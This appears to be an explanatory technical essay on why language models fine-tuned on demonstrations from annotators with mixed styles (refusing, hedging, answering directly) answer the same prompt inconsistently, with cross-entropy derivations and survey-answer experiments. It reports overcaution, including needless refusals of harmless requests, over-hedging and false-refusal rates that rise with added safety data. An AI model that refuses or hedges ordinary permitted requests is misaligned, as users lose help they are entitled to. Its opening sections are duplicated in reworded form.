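# How mixed annotator styles make fine-tuned language models inconsistent

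## Demonstration data with several answer styles

Companies build chat assistants by fine-tuning a pretrained language model on example responses, many of them written by paid annotators. Annotators handle borderline requests differently. Some refuse, some answer with warnings, and some just answer. A model trained on all their responses learns this variety, so a user who asks it the same question twice can get a refusal the first time and a full answer the second.

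### Tokens, demonstrations and the loss

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a response, the software around the model picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks an end marker. Sampling picks each token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.40 is picked about 40 times out of 100. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same response every time, apart from the effects of small numerical differences. Chat services commonly use sampling, which is why users can see different responses to the same prompt.

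A demonstration is a prompt paired with a response that an annotator has written for the model to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further to predict these responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and much-copied case, OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, gathered demonstrations for roughly 13,000 prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta stopped collecting annotations for its own chat model at 27,540. Both companies then took the models trained on demonstrations and trained them further with reinforcement learning on human comparisons between outputs.

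SFT lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token the annotator wrote, averaged over the tokens of the demonstrated responses.

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats, and an event of probability 1/e has a loss of one nat. A token to which the model gave probability 0.40 has a loss of 0.92 nats, and one at 0.05 has a loss of 3.00. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to what the annotators wrote, regardless of whether a response was wise or whether two annotators contradicted each other. Where annotators disagree, the model minimizes the loss by giving each alternative a probability equal to its share of the data.

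### One question, three answers

Suppose a user writes that they have had two glasses of wine and asks whether they can still take ibuprofen for a headache. One annotator responds: "I'm sorry, but I can't give medical advice. Please ask a doctor or pharmacist." Another writes: "I'm not a doctor, but an ordinary dose is probably fine for most adults. Alcohol and ibuprofen both irritate the stomach, so check with a pharmacist if you have had ulcers or take other medicines." A third writes: "Yes. One ordinary dose is fine for most healthy adults. Take it with food."

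The three answer styles are refusing, hedging and answering directly. A prompt is contested if different annotators would respond to it in different styles, and a style's share is the proportion of responses to that prompt in that style. The first two annotators both mention a pharmacist, but they differ in style because only the second tells the user anything about ibuprofen.

Researchers classify these styles differently. *Jagged Judges* (2026) counts a response as hedged if it contains opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty or caveats, which fits the second annotator well. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) has separate classes for a bare refusal, a refusal with reasons, and a refusal that offers related information instead. Glass and Miron (2026), in *CompOrca*, use only two classes and put responses with caveats or disclaimers in the same class as plain answers, so the second and third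 annotators would be indistinguishable in their data.

The measured share of a style depends so much on how the style is defined that a share reported without its definition is almost meaningless. In a check by Glass and Miron, one language model judged every example five times, and a second model then judged a sample using the same instructions. The second model agreed on only 19.5% of the sampled examples that the first had labeled noncompliant all five times. Most of the disagreements involved responses stating that the input did not support an answer, which the second model tended to label compliant.

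### Why annotators differ

Some of the variety comes from changes in the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues write that OpenAI's labelling instructions "evolved over the course of the project", and that they amended confusing or inconsistent parts. Demonstrations from the first and last months of such a project can follow different rules and still be in the same dataset. Contractors labelling training data had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but OpenAI reversed this order for the final evaluations.

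The evaluation instructions, though careful, also left room for different interpretations. Raters were instructed to prefer the more helpful of two outputs if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, except in high-stakes domains such as medical advice. A rater could treat the ibuprofen question as medical advice or as the kind of routine information printed on the packet. The instructions left hard trade-offs to the rater's "best judgment". These rules applied to rating, but the contractors who wrote demonstrations also had to use their own judgment about potentially harmful outputs.

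Meta gave its writers the opposite priority. According to *Llama 2*, they had to put harmlessness above informativeness and helpfulness whenever a prompt could lead to a problematic response. Medical advice fell under a risk category called "unqualified advice", and writers were advised to answer risky prompts by addressing any immediate safety concern, explaining the risks, and then adding further information if possible. Following this pattern would probably produce a hedged answer to the ibuprofen question, while an annotator who followed OpenAI's training rule would probably have answered directly. A developer who pools data from two projects like these gets both styles, even if every annotator followed their instructions.

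A small clause in the instructions to annotators can have a large effect on a model's answers. InstructGPT tended to over-hedge. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, it responded that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from an instruction to reward epistemic humility, through its effect on the comparison data rather than the demonstrations, but they did not test this with an experiment. The same instruction would probably also lead people to hedge when writing demonstrations.

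Vendors are another source of variation. Meta found in *Llama 2* that different annotation platforms and vendors could lead to "markedly different downstream model performance". This is only indirect evidence about refusals because it concerns performance in general, but firms that recruit and train their own annotators probably differ in how cautious their answers are too.

*Llama 2* reports that even proficient annotators write "with significant variation", and that a model fine-tuned on their work learns this diversity, including the worst-written examples. One of Meta's published demonstrations shows how cautious an annotator can be. The prompt asks for a brutal roast of the user, with swearing. The response opens "I'm sorry, but I cannot comply" and suggests constructive feedback instead, though plenty of people would have written the roast.

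Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time when choosing between finished outputs. This figure does not measure how often one labeler would refuse a prompt that another would answer, and most disagreement on ordinary requests is presumably about quality. Labelers may well agree less than average about what to refuse, since *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) points out that such judgments can vary with cultural, legal and personal perspective.

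Companies try to make their annotators more consistent. OpenAI screened its contractors, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with researchers on flagging sensitive speech. Meta required applicants to agree with its criteria on 80% of the answers in a test that covered sensitive topics, and reviewers then approved, edited or rejected each annotation. But applicants could still pass Meta's test while disagreeing with its criteria on up to a fifth of the answers, and I expect those disagreements to be on borderline questions. A developer can go further and rewrite the demonstrations into one style before training.

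## Demonstration data with several answer styles

Companies that build chat assistants take a language model pretrained on a large body of text and train it further on example responses, many of them written by paid annotators. Given the same borderline request, some annotators refuse, some answer with warnings, and some answer without them. A model trained on all their responses learns all three styles, so a user who asks it the same question twice can get a refusal the first time and a full answer the second.

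### Tokens, demonstrations and the loss

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. To produce a response, the software around the model picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until an end marker comes up. The software can sample, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities, so that a token with probability 0.40 turns up in about 40 tries out of 100. It can also use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and therefore gives the same response to the same prompt every time, small numerical differences aside. Chat services commonly sample, so users can see different responses to the same prompt.

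A demonstration is a prompt paired with a response that an annotator wrote for the model to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of the model to predict these responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and influential case, OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, gathered demonstrations for roughly 13,000 prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta stopped collecting annotations for its chat model at 27,540. Both companies then trained the fine-tuned models further, using reinforcement learning on human comparisons between outputs.

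SFT lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token the annotator wrote, averaged over the tokens of the demonstrated responses.

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

With natural logarithms, loss is measured in nats, and an event of probability 1/e has a loss of one nat. A token to which the model gave probability 0.40 has a loss of 0.92 nats, and one at 0.05 has a loss of 3.00. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to what the annotators wrote, not on whether a response was wise or whether two annotators contradicted each other. Where annotators disagree, the model minimizes its loss by giving each alternative a probability equal to its share of the demonstrations.

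### One question, three answers

Suppose a user has had two glasses of wine and asks whether they can still take ibuprofen for a headache. One annotator writes, "I'm sorry, but I can't give medical advice. Please ask a doctor or pharmacist." Another writes, "I'm not a doctor, but an ordinary dose is probably fine for most adults. Alcohol and ibuprofen both irritate the stomach, so check with a pharmacist if you have had ulcers or take other medicines." A third writes, "Yes. One ordinary dose is fine for most healthy adults. Take it with food."

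The three answer styles are refusing, hedging and answering directly. Hedging differs from refusing in that the user still gets the information. The first two annotators both mention a pharmacist, but only the second tells the user anything about ibuprofen. A prompt is contested if different annotators would respond to it in different styles, and a style's share is the proportion of responses to that prompt in that style.

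Researchers define these styles differently. *Jagged Judges* (2026) counts a response as hedged if it contains opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty or caveats, which fits the second annotator well. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) has separate classes for a bare refusal, a refusal with reasons, and a refusal that offers related information instead. *CompOrca* (Glass and Miron, 2026) uses only two classes and puts responses with caveats or disclaimers in the same class as plain answers, so its labels would not distinguish the second annotator from the third.

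A check by Glass and Miron suggests that the measured share of a style depends heavily on how the style is defined, so a share is hard to interpret without its definition. They had one language model label every example five times, then gave a sample to a second model with the same instructions. Of the examples that the first model had labeled noncompliant all five times, the second gave the same label to only 19.5%. The disagreements came mainly from responses stating that the input did not support an answer, which the second model usually labeled compliant.

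### Why annotators differ

Some of the variety comes from the instructions given to annotators. Ouyang and colleagues write that OpenAI's instructions "evolved over the course of the project" and that they amended them where they were confusing or inconsistent. Demonstrations from the first and last months of such a project can therefore follow different rules but be part of the same dataset. OpenAI also told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

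The evaluation instructions were careful but also left much open. Raters had to prefer the more helpful of two outputs if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was in a high-stakes domain such as medical advice. A rater could treat the ibuprofen question as medical advice or as routine information found in any packet leaflet. For hard trade-offs, raters had to use their "best judgment". These rules applied to rating, but the contractors who wrote demonstrations also had to use their own judgment about potentially harmful outputs.

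Meta gave its writers the opposite priority. According to *Llama 2*, they had to place harmlessness above informativeness and helpfulness whenever a prompt could lead to a problematic response. Medical advice belonged to a risk category called "unqualified advice". For risky prompts, Meta recommended that writers address any immediate safety concern, explain the risks, and then add further information if possible. Following that pattern on the ibuprofen question would tend to produce a hedged answer, while an annotator who followed OpenAI's training rule would probably have answered directly. A developer who pools data from two projects like these gets both kinds of answer, even if every annotator followed instructions.

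A single clause in the annotators' instructions may be enough to shift the style of the answers. InstructGPT tended to over-hedge. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, it responded that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from an instruction to reward epistemic humility. They propose that the instruction affected the model through the comparison data, not the demonstrations, and they did not test this. The same instruction would plausibly also lead people to hedge when writing responses themselves.

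Vendors are another source of variation. In *Llama 2*, Meta found that different annotation platforms and vendors could lead to "markedly different downstream model performance". This is only indirect evidence about refusals because it concerns performance in general, but firms that recruit and train their own annotators probably differ in caution too.

*Llama 2* reports that even proficient annotators write "with significant variation", and that a model fine-tuned on their work learns that variation, including the poorly written responses. One of Meta's published demonstrations shows how cautious a response can be. The prompt asks for a brutal roast of the user, with swearing. Many people would have written the roast, but the response opens "I'm sorry, but I cannot comply" and suggests constructive feedback instead.

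Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. This figure measures agreement about finished outputs, not how often one labeler would refuse a prompt that another would answer. On ordinary requests, most disagreement is presumably about quality. Labelers may well disagree more than average about refusals, since judgments about what to refuse can vary with cultural, legal and personal perspective, as von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cannot or Should Not?*.

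Companies try to reduce these differences between annotators. OpenAI screened its contractors, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with researchers on flagging sensitive speech. Meta's applicants had to agree with its criteria on 80% of the answers in a test that covered sensitive topics, and reviewers then approved, edited or rejected each annotation. But an 80% pass mark still allows a fair amount of disagreement, most likely on borderline questions. A developer can go further and rewrite the demonstrations into one style before training.

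### Refusals in more recent data

Much instruction data now comes from models instead of people, but it still mixes answer styles. Glass and Miron used a judge model to label all 4.23 million examples of OpenOrca, a public corpus with responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Over five passes, the judge labelled 94.75% of the examples compliant every time, 1.28% noncompliant every time, and the remaining 3.97% inconsistently. The corpus therefore contains both answers and refusals. However, these figures are a poor guide to contested prompts, because many of the noncompliant responses concern tasks that nobody could complete, such as a reading question whose passage lacks the answer, and the split cases reflect the judge's inconsistent labelling rather than disagreement between writers.

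Developers of commercial models mostly don't publish the share of each answer style in their data. von Recum and colleagues collected over 8,600 refusals from public datasets partly because developers keep most of theirs proprietary. Meta measured how often its model wrongly refused 210 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet. As Meta mixed more safety data into training, the rate rose from 15% to 27%, while on ordinary prompts it never passed about 0.05%. These rates count refusals across prompts, not across repeated tries at one prompt, but they suggest that the composition of the data matters most when the request is borderline.

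Recent guidelines can be strict about how a refusal should sound. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes an OpenAI guideline that limits a typical refusal to one sentence, with a brief apology ("Sorry, ...") and a statement of inability, and no preaching. It also compares how three companies' models responded to a request for a phishing message. GPT-4.1 opened with "Sorry", Claude 3.7 with "I apologize", and Gemini 2 with "Okay", followed by a rebuke. Refusals within one company can therefore be nearly identical in wording. Direct answers have no such formula, and their openings vary with the subject.

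### Many responses to one prompt, or one response each

Demonstration datasets rarely contain many annotators' responses to the same prompt, which would show mixed styles most clearly. In the demonstrations that Meta published, the annotator wrote both the prompt and the response, so nobody else responded to that prompt. OpenAI filtered out prompts that shared a long opening passage with another. When each prompt has only one response, mixed styles appear only across similar prompts. For example, one annotator might refuse a question about wine and ibuprofen while another cheerfully answers one about beer and aspirin.

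Training a model on similar prompts answered in different styles has nearly the same effect as training it on one prompt answered in several styles, provided that nothing in the prompts' wording reveals who wrote each response. The model computes its probabilities from the text of the prompt, and similar prompts tend to get similar probabilities. It can memorise some individual prompt-response pairs. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained for 16 epochs (passes through the data) and saw overfitting on held-out text after the first. But a new user's question is usually not in the training set, so the model can rely only on similar examples, which mix several styles.

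The wording of a prompt can sometimes predict the style of its demonstration answer. Meta gathered safety demonstrations separately from helpfulness demonstrations, and the safety writers first had to invent prompts that might draw an unsafe response. A medical question that seems designed to elicit unsafe advice would then come with a cautious response more often than one that seems merely curious, and the model could learn the difference. Its answers would then vary less when a user repeats a question exactly and more when the user rephrases it. This is an inference from how Meta collected the data, and the size of the effect would have to be measured.

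### A running example

Suppose annotators answer the ibuprofen question, or a hundred questions so similar that the wording doesn't help predict which annotator wrote the answer. In this invented example, they answer directly in 50% of cases, refuse in 30% and hedge in 20%. Every refusal begins with "I'm sorry". Half the hedges begin with "I'm not a doctor" and half with "It" (e.g. "It depends on your stomach"). The direct answers are spread evenly over ten other first words: "Yes", "Most", "You", "One", "Two", "For", "An", "Taking", "After" and "Generally".

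| First word | Refusing | Hedging | Answering directly | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 |
| "It" | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Each of the ten other words | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| All first words together | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The example treats "I'm" as one token. Many models would split it in two, but that would not change the numbers, because every response here that starts with "I" starts with "I'm".

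Assuming that the first word or two settle a response's style is a stronger simplification, because some responses open in one style and continue in another. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), some responses that an automatic panel judged to be refusals start as if to comply, for instance by offering help with creative writing before declining to write fake reviews. Fixed phrases can also mislead. When Glass and Miron tried a standard list of refusal phrases on OpenOrca, their judge had unanimously called 81% of the flagged responses compliant. However, the list was built for the short, formulaic refusals that harmful requests draw, and "I'm sorry, but I can't give medical advice" is much closer to those than to a remark about a missing passage.

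In the example, responses in two styles begin with "I'm". Together they have probability 0.40, with 0.30 continuing with "sorry" and 0.10 with "not". After "I'm", the next word is therefore "sorry" with probability 0.75 and "not" with probability 0.25. The first two words of any response are enough to identify its style.

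## Why minimising cross-entropy reproduces the mixture of styles

In the running example, annotators refuse the ibuprofen question 30% of the time. Suppose for the moment that a model only has to choose between refusing and responding in some other way, and let q be its probability of refusing. Each refusal in the training data raises the model's log-odds of refusing by an amount proportional to 1 − q. Each other response lowers them by an amount proportional to q. Both amounts come from differentiating the loss, which is −log q for a refusal and −log(1 − q) for anything else. Over many demonstrations, the increases and decreases cancel when

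0.30 × (1 − q) = 0.70 × q

and the only solution is q = 0.30. At q = 0.05 the average increase is 0.285 and the average decrease 0.035, so training makes the model refuse more often. At q = 0.95 the figures are 0.015 and 0.665, and training makes it refuse less often. The refusal rate settles only when it equals the annotators' rate.

### Entropy plus divergence

The same result holds for any number of styles, and for whole responses. Let p(y) be the probability that an annotator's response to the prompt is y, and let q(y) be the probability that the model gives to y. The expected loss per response is the cross-entropy

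H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

This is the loss summed over all the tokens of a response. Dividing by the number of tokens in the training set, as the formula in the previous section does, changes the scale of the loss and leaves its minimum where it was. Adding and subtracting Σ p(y) log p(y) splits the cross-entropy into two terms:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

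H(p) is the entropy of the annotators' distribution, which measures how unpredictable their responses are. If y stands for the style alone, with shares of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the entropy is 1.03 nats. Training cannot reduce H(p), because it does not depend on the model's distribution q. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the annotators' distribution to the model's, which is the extra loss caused by the difference between them.

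The divergence is never negative, and the proof takes one line. For any positive x, log x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = q(y)/p(y) gives

−KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [q(y) / p(y)] ≤ Σ q(y) − Σ p(y) ≤ 0

The divergence is therefore zero only if q(y) = p(y) for every response y, so only a model that matches p has the lowest possible loss.

Statisticians call a loss with this property a strictly proper scoring rule and use such rules to grade forecasters. A weather forecaster graded by log loss does best by announcing a 30% chance of rain on days when it rains 30% of the time. A fine-tuned language model is in effect a good forecaster of what the next annotator would write. The inconsistency arises when a service samples its responses from that forecast, because a 30% probability of refusal then makes the service refuse 30% of the time.

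### Pooling the annotators

So far p has stood for all the annotators together. Suppose instead that annotator k writes a fraction w_k of the demonstrations for prompts of this kind and produces response y with probability p_k(y). The expected loss over the pooled data is

Σ_k w_k H(p_k, q) = −Σ_y [Σ_k w_k p_k(y)] log q(y)

The right-hand side is again a cross-entropy, with the bracketed term in place of p(y), so the optimal model is the weighted mixture q(y) = Σ_k w_k p_k(y).

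A style's weight in the mixture is its share of the demonstrations, regardless of how many people wrote them. One annotator who writes 30% of the data and always refuses has the same effect as thirty who each write 1% and always refuse. An annotator who refuses on some days and answers on others has the same effect as two colleagues who disagree. A developer who makes each annotator self-consistent but doesn't resolve the differences between them may therefore end up with exactly the same model as before.

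The entropy of the mixture also splits into two parts:

H(p) = Σ_k w_k H(p_k) + Σ_k w_k KL(p_k‖p)

The first part is the annotators' own variability, and the second is the loss from not knowing which annotator wrote the response. If every annotator in the example always used one style, knowing the annotator would remove all 1.03 nats of uncertainty about style. Using any clue in the prompt to the annotator's identity therefore lowers the loss, so a model that can pick up such clues will learn to use them.

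### When the result holds

The derivation assumes that the prompt gives no clue about which annotator wrote the response. If it does, each weight w_k becomes the probability, given the prompt, that annotator k wrote the response. Suppose that questions mentioning a brand of painkiller come mostly from a vendor whose annotators refuse 60% of them. The optimal model then refuses about 60% of the questions with a brand name and a smaller share of those without, matching the annotators' refusal rate on each kind of question.

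The model must also be able to represent the mixture. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical analysis of next-token prediction, calls this assumption realizability and makes it throughout. The assumption is mild for three styles, since a language model can output any set of probabilities for the first few words. Getting the right probabilities for each kind of contested prompt is harder.

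Too much capacity causes a different problem. A large model trained for many passes can memorise the single response paired with each prompt. Its training loss then approaches zero, well below the entropy of the mixture, and it answers each training prompt in the style of that prompt's annotator. The mixture minimises the loss on fresh responses, which developers estimate with held-out data. If training continues long after the held-out loss has stopped falling, the model can therefore depart from the mixture, at least on the prompts it has seen.

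The third condition is enough data. With 100 relevant demonstrations, the observed share of refusals has a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points around the true 30%, so a model could easily learn 25% or 35%.

A technical detail of the training code matters here as well. The mixture is optimal if every token in the dataset counts equally. Some code could instead average the loss within each response first, and then a token in a short response counts for more. If refusals run to 15 tokens and all other responses to 60, the effective weight of refusing at the first word is

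(0.30 / 15) / (0.30 / 15 + 0.70 / 60) ≈ 0.63

The model would then refuse about 63% of the time, even though annotators refuse 30% of the time in the data. Real differences in length are rarely so regular, but refusals do tend to be short.

### How a single response stays in one style

A mixture of refusals and answers might suggest muddled responses that refuse in one sentence and give a dose in the next. This mostly doesn't happen, and the reason lies in how the mixture works out token by token. By the chain rule of probability, the model's probability for a response is a product:

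q(y) = q(y₁) × q(y₂ | y₁) × q(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × …

If the product equals the annotators' mixture for every response, each factor must equal the annotators' own distribution over the next token, among the responses that begin with the same words. Grouping the responses by style s, with share w_s, gives

q(next token | text so far) = Σ_s P(s | text so far) × p_s(next token | text so far)

where P(s | text so far) is proportional to w_s × p_s(text so far). This is Bayes' rule. The style shares are the prior, and every word already written is evidence about the style.

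The earlier figures for "I'm" follow from this rule. All refusals and half of the hedges begin with "I'm", so their weights are 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 and 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10. Dividing each weight by their sum, 0.40, gives a probability of 0.75 for refusing and 0.25 for hedging. The next word then determines whether the response refuses or hedges.

| Text so far | Refusing | Hedging | Answering directly |
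|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| "I'm" | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| "I'm sorry" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "I'm not" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "It" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Yes" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The formula describes only the next-token probabilities that a matching model outputs. The model may compute them without representing the style probabilities as separate quantities anywhere in the network.

In the example, no annotator writes "Take it with food" after "I'm sorry", so a model that matches the annotators gives that continuation no probability. The model conditions each later word on the opening, so the rest of the response stays in the same style and is coherent, because each annotator's response was coherent.

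If a user asks the same question again in a new chat, the model starts from the first row of the table, and the first response doesn't affect the second. The two responses have the same style with probability 0.50² + 0.30² + 0.20² = 0.38, so their styles differ 62% of the time. These probabilities may not hold if the user asks again in the same chat, because the first response is then part of the text so far and can affect the second.

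Real responses can leave the style undecided for longer. Suppose one refusal in six began "I'm not a doctor, so I can't say", and the rest began "I'm sorry". After "I'm not a doctor", the probability of refusing would then be 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10), or one third, and the style would remain undecided until after the comma. A model might also occasionally switch style halfway through a response, either because some annotators did or because its probabilities are slightly off.

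Errors of that kind add up over a long response. If every response belongs to exactly one style, the divergence for whole responses is the divergence between the style shares plus the average divergence within each style. Chen and colleagues prove that this total can grow in proportion to response length. For one simple family of models, they show that for any fitting method that returns a model from the family, there are data on which the divergence is at least H/(4n) with probability at least 0.25, where H is the number of tokens per response and n is the number of training examples. A model can therefore get the style shares nearly right, which depend mainly on the first few words, and still diverge from the annotators over a long response.

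### Tests on survey answers

Survey questions are convenient for testing the theory because the share of people who gave each answer is known. If the question is multiple-choice, each answer is a single letter, so researchers can compare these shares directly with the model's next-token probabilities.

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned Meta's small chat model Llama-3.2 1B Instruct on answers from OpinionQA, a set of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Jo trained on 70% of the questions and kept 15% for testing. Jo compared the model's answers with the respondents' using the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability must move along the answer scale, and how far, to make the two distributions match. The mean distance was 0.22 before training and 0.13 on the test questions afterwards.

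The model moved clearly towards the human shares on questions it had never seen, but it did not reach them. Its distance from them was still 0.12 on its own training questions, so poor generalisation explains little of the remaining gap. Part of the gain may also have little to do with individual questions. When Jo rescaled the model's logits (the raw scores it converts into probabilities) by one common factor, without training the model, the distance fell to 0.17, about half of the improvement that training gave.

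Open-ended answers were much harder. Jo repeated the experiment with questions from the game show *Family Feud*, which asks panels of 100 people things like "Besides books, name something people read" (49 said magazines and 43 said newspapers). The model trained on only 10% of 8,714 questions. Jo sampled 100 short answers to each question from the model, grouped the synonyms, and measured the total variation distance between the model's answers and the panel's, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. On test questions the mean distance was still 0.67, an improvement of 7 percentage points. For a fifth of these questions, none of the model's answers matched any of the panel's.

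Some of that failure comes from the sampling method, which drew from only the six most probable tokens at each step, so even a perfect model could have lost some of the panel's rarer answers. Answer styles are probably closer to the survey case, since there are only a few and the first words usually determine which one the answer follows. The evidence comes from one workshop paper on a model with a billion parameters, so I would not rely heavily on the exact distances.

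Jo's training data also gave the full distribution of answers to each question, whereas an annotator supplies only one response. In theory this doesn't matter, since averaging −log q over many single responses gives the same cross-entropy. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on several versions of 3,229 Pew questions. One version gave the full distribution, another gave only the most common answer, and two gave single answers repeated in proportion to their frequency, with a total of 50 or 100 copies. The table shows the Wasserstein distance to the human answers on two sets of test questions.

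| Training data | OpinionQA | General Social Survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer only | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| Single answers, 50 copies | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| Single answers, 100 copies | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| Full distribution | 0.106 | 0.121 |

Training on single answers in the right proportions worked almost as well as training on the full distribution. The differences in the table are all smaller than the rounding errors that Suh and colleagues quote (about 0.01 for 50 copies and 0.005 for 100), although they argue that the remaining gap is too large for rounding to explain. Training on only the most common answer left the model far from the human shares, as the theory predicts, because that data contains no disagreement. For comparison, the untrained model scored 0.173 on OpinionQA with the best of three prompt formats, and a random subsample of the human respondents scored 0.031.

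In the same experiments, each prompt identified the writer by group, such as people living in the South of the United States, and the trained model's answer shares varied by group. Its pattern of disagreement between groups resembled the human pattern, even for groups missing from the training data, whereas the untrained model's pattern looked nothing like it.

Starting from a chat model made little difference on OpinionQA. Llama-2-7B-chat began with a distance of 0.308, because it put most of its probability on one particular letter, and fine-tuning reduced this to 0.109. A model that puts most of its probability on one answer can evidently go back to a mixture if the fine-tuning data are mixed.

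Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, study the situation closest to that of a developer with many annotators. They trained on 2.9 million individual answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments, with each prompt describing one participant. Fine-tuning reduced Llama3-8B's distance to the human answers from 0.219 to 0.153 on experiments absent from the training data, and to 0.077 when they held out only some conditions of each experiment. In the second case, resampling the real participants gave a distance of 0.090, so the model's error was within ordinary sampling variation.

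Fine-tuning made predictions for individual participants less accurate. On the unseen experiments, accuracy fell from 70.3% to 69.1% for Llama3-8B and from 72.9% to 69.5% for Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from Alibaba, though both had moved closer to the human distribution. Kolluri and colleagues explain that a model with the right spread of answers can make larger errors about individuals than one that always predicts the average. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, raised Llama3-8B's accuracy to 72.6% but left its distance from the human distribution at 0.185. Matching the human proportions seems to be a property of cross-entropy in particular, and fine-tuning with another objective need not produce it.

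### Tests with refusals

Opinions on a survey scale differ from response styles such as refusals. A direct test would fine-tune a model on contested prompts with known proportions of refusals, hedges and direct answers, sample many responses to new prompts of the same kind, and compare their proportions with those in the training data. No published experiment of this sort has turned up. The test would be inexpensive, since a thousand samples from one prompt are enough to estimate a 30% share with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

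*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), reports the nearest equivalent experiment. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice exam questions, some of which were unfamiliar to the pretrained model. In one training set, the correct answers to the unfamiliar questions were B half the time and C half the time. The trained model favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions, but its predictions approached 50% B and 50% C as the questions became less familiar. A second model, whose training answers were spread evenly over all four letters, approached an even spread. When a model has no basis for matching answers to questions, it predicts answers in the proportions found in its training data, and a contested prompt creates much the same situation.

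Kang and colleagues also tested a simple form of refusal with trivia questions. When every unfamiliar training question had the answer "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. Another model was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were not linked to unfamiliar questions, and its responses did not vary with familiarity. So the number of refusals in the data was not enough to predict when the model would refuse. The shares of "I don't know" responses appear only in a plot, so it is hard to tell how closely they match the training proportions.

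A topic's familiarity is another possible clue in the prompt, and developers could easily overlook it. If annotators tend to refuse questions about obscure drugs, the model may learn to refuse questions about obscure topics in general.

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) includes a fine-tuning mixture of 90% refusals and 10% answers, in which the task in the prompt determines whether the correct output is a refusal. The model with the lowest loss would refuse every example of one task and none of the other, so the experiment tests how selectively a model can refuse and provides little evidence about mixed annotators.

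### Styles that are rare in the data

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuned models vary less than a perfect match to their training data would imply. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which scores the overlap in words and phrases between responses to the same prompt, up to a maximum of 100. On short instructions, Mistral-12B's score rose from 12.7 before fine-tuning to 44.5 after. Overlap rose in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The exception was Qwen-3-8B on story writing, which they attribute to its earlier training because the model kept trying to reason step by step.

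The paper attributes the narrowing partly to forgetting what the model learned in pretraining, and partly to neglect of rare patterns in the fine-tuning data. The second explanation would contradict the mixture result, since a model that ignores rare styles does not reproduce the proportions. The evidence for it comes from focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that multiplies each token's loss by (1 − q)^γ, which gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well. With focal loss, Mistral-12B's overlap score dropped to 29.3, and a judge model rated the quality of its responses almost as highly.

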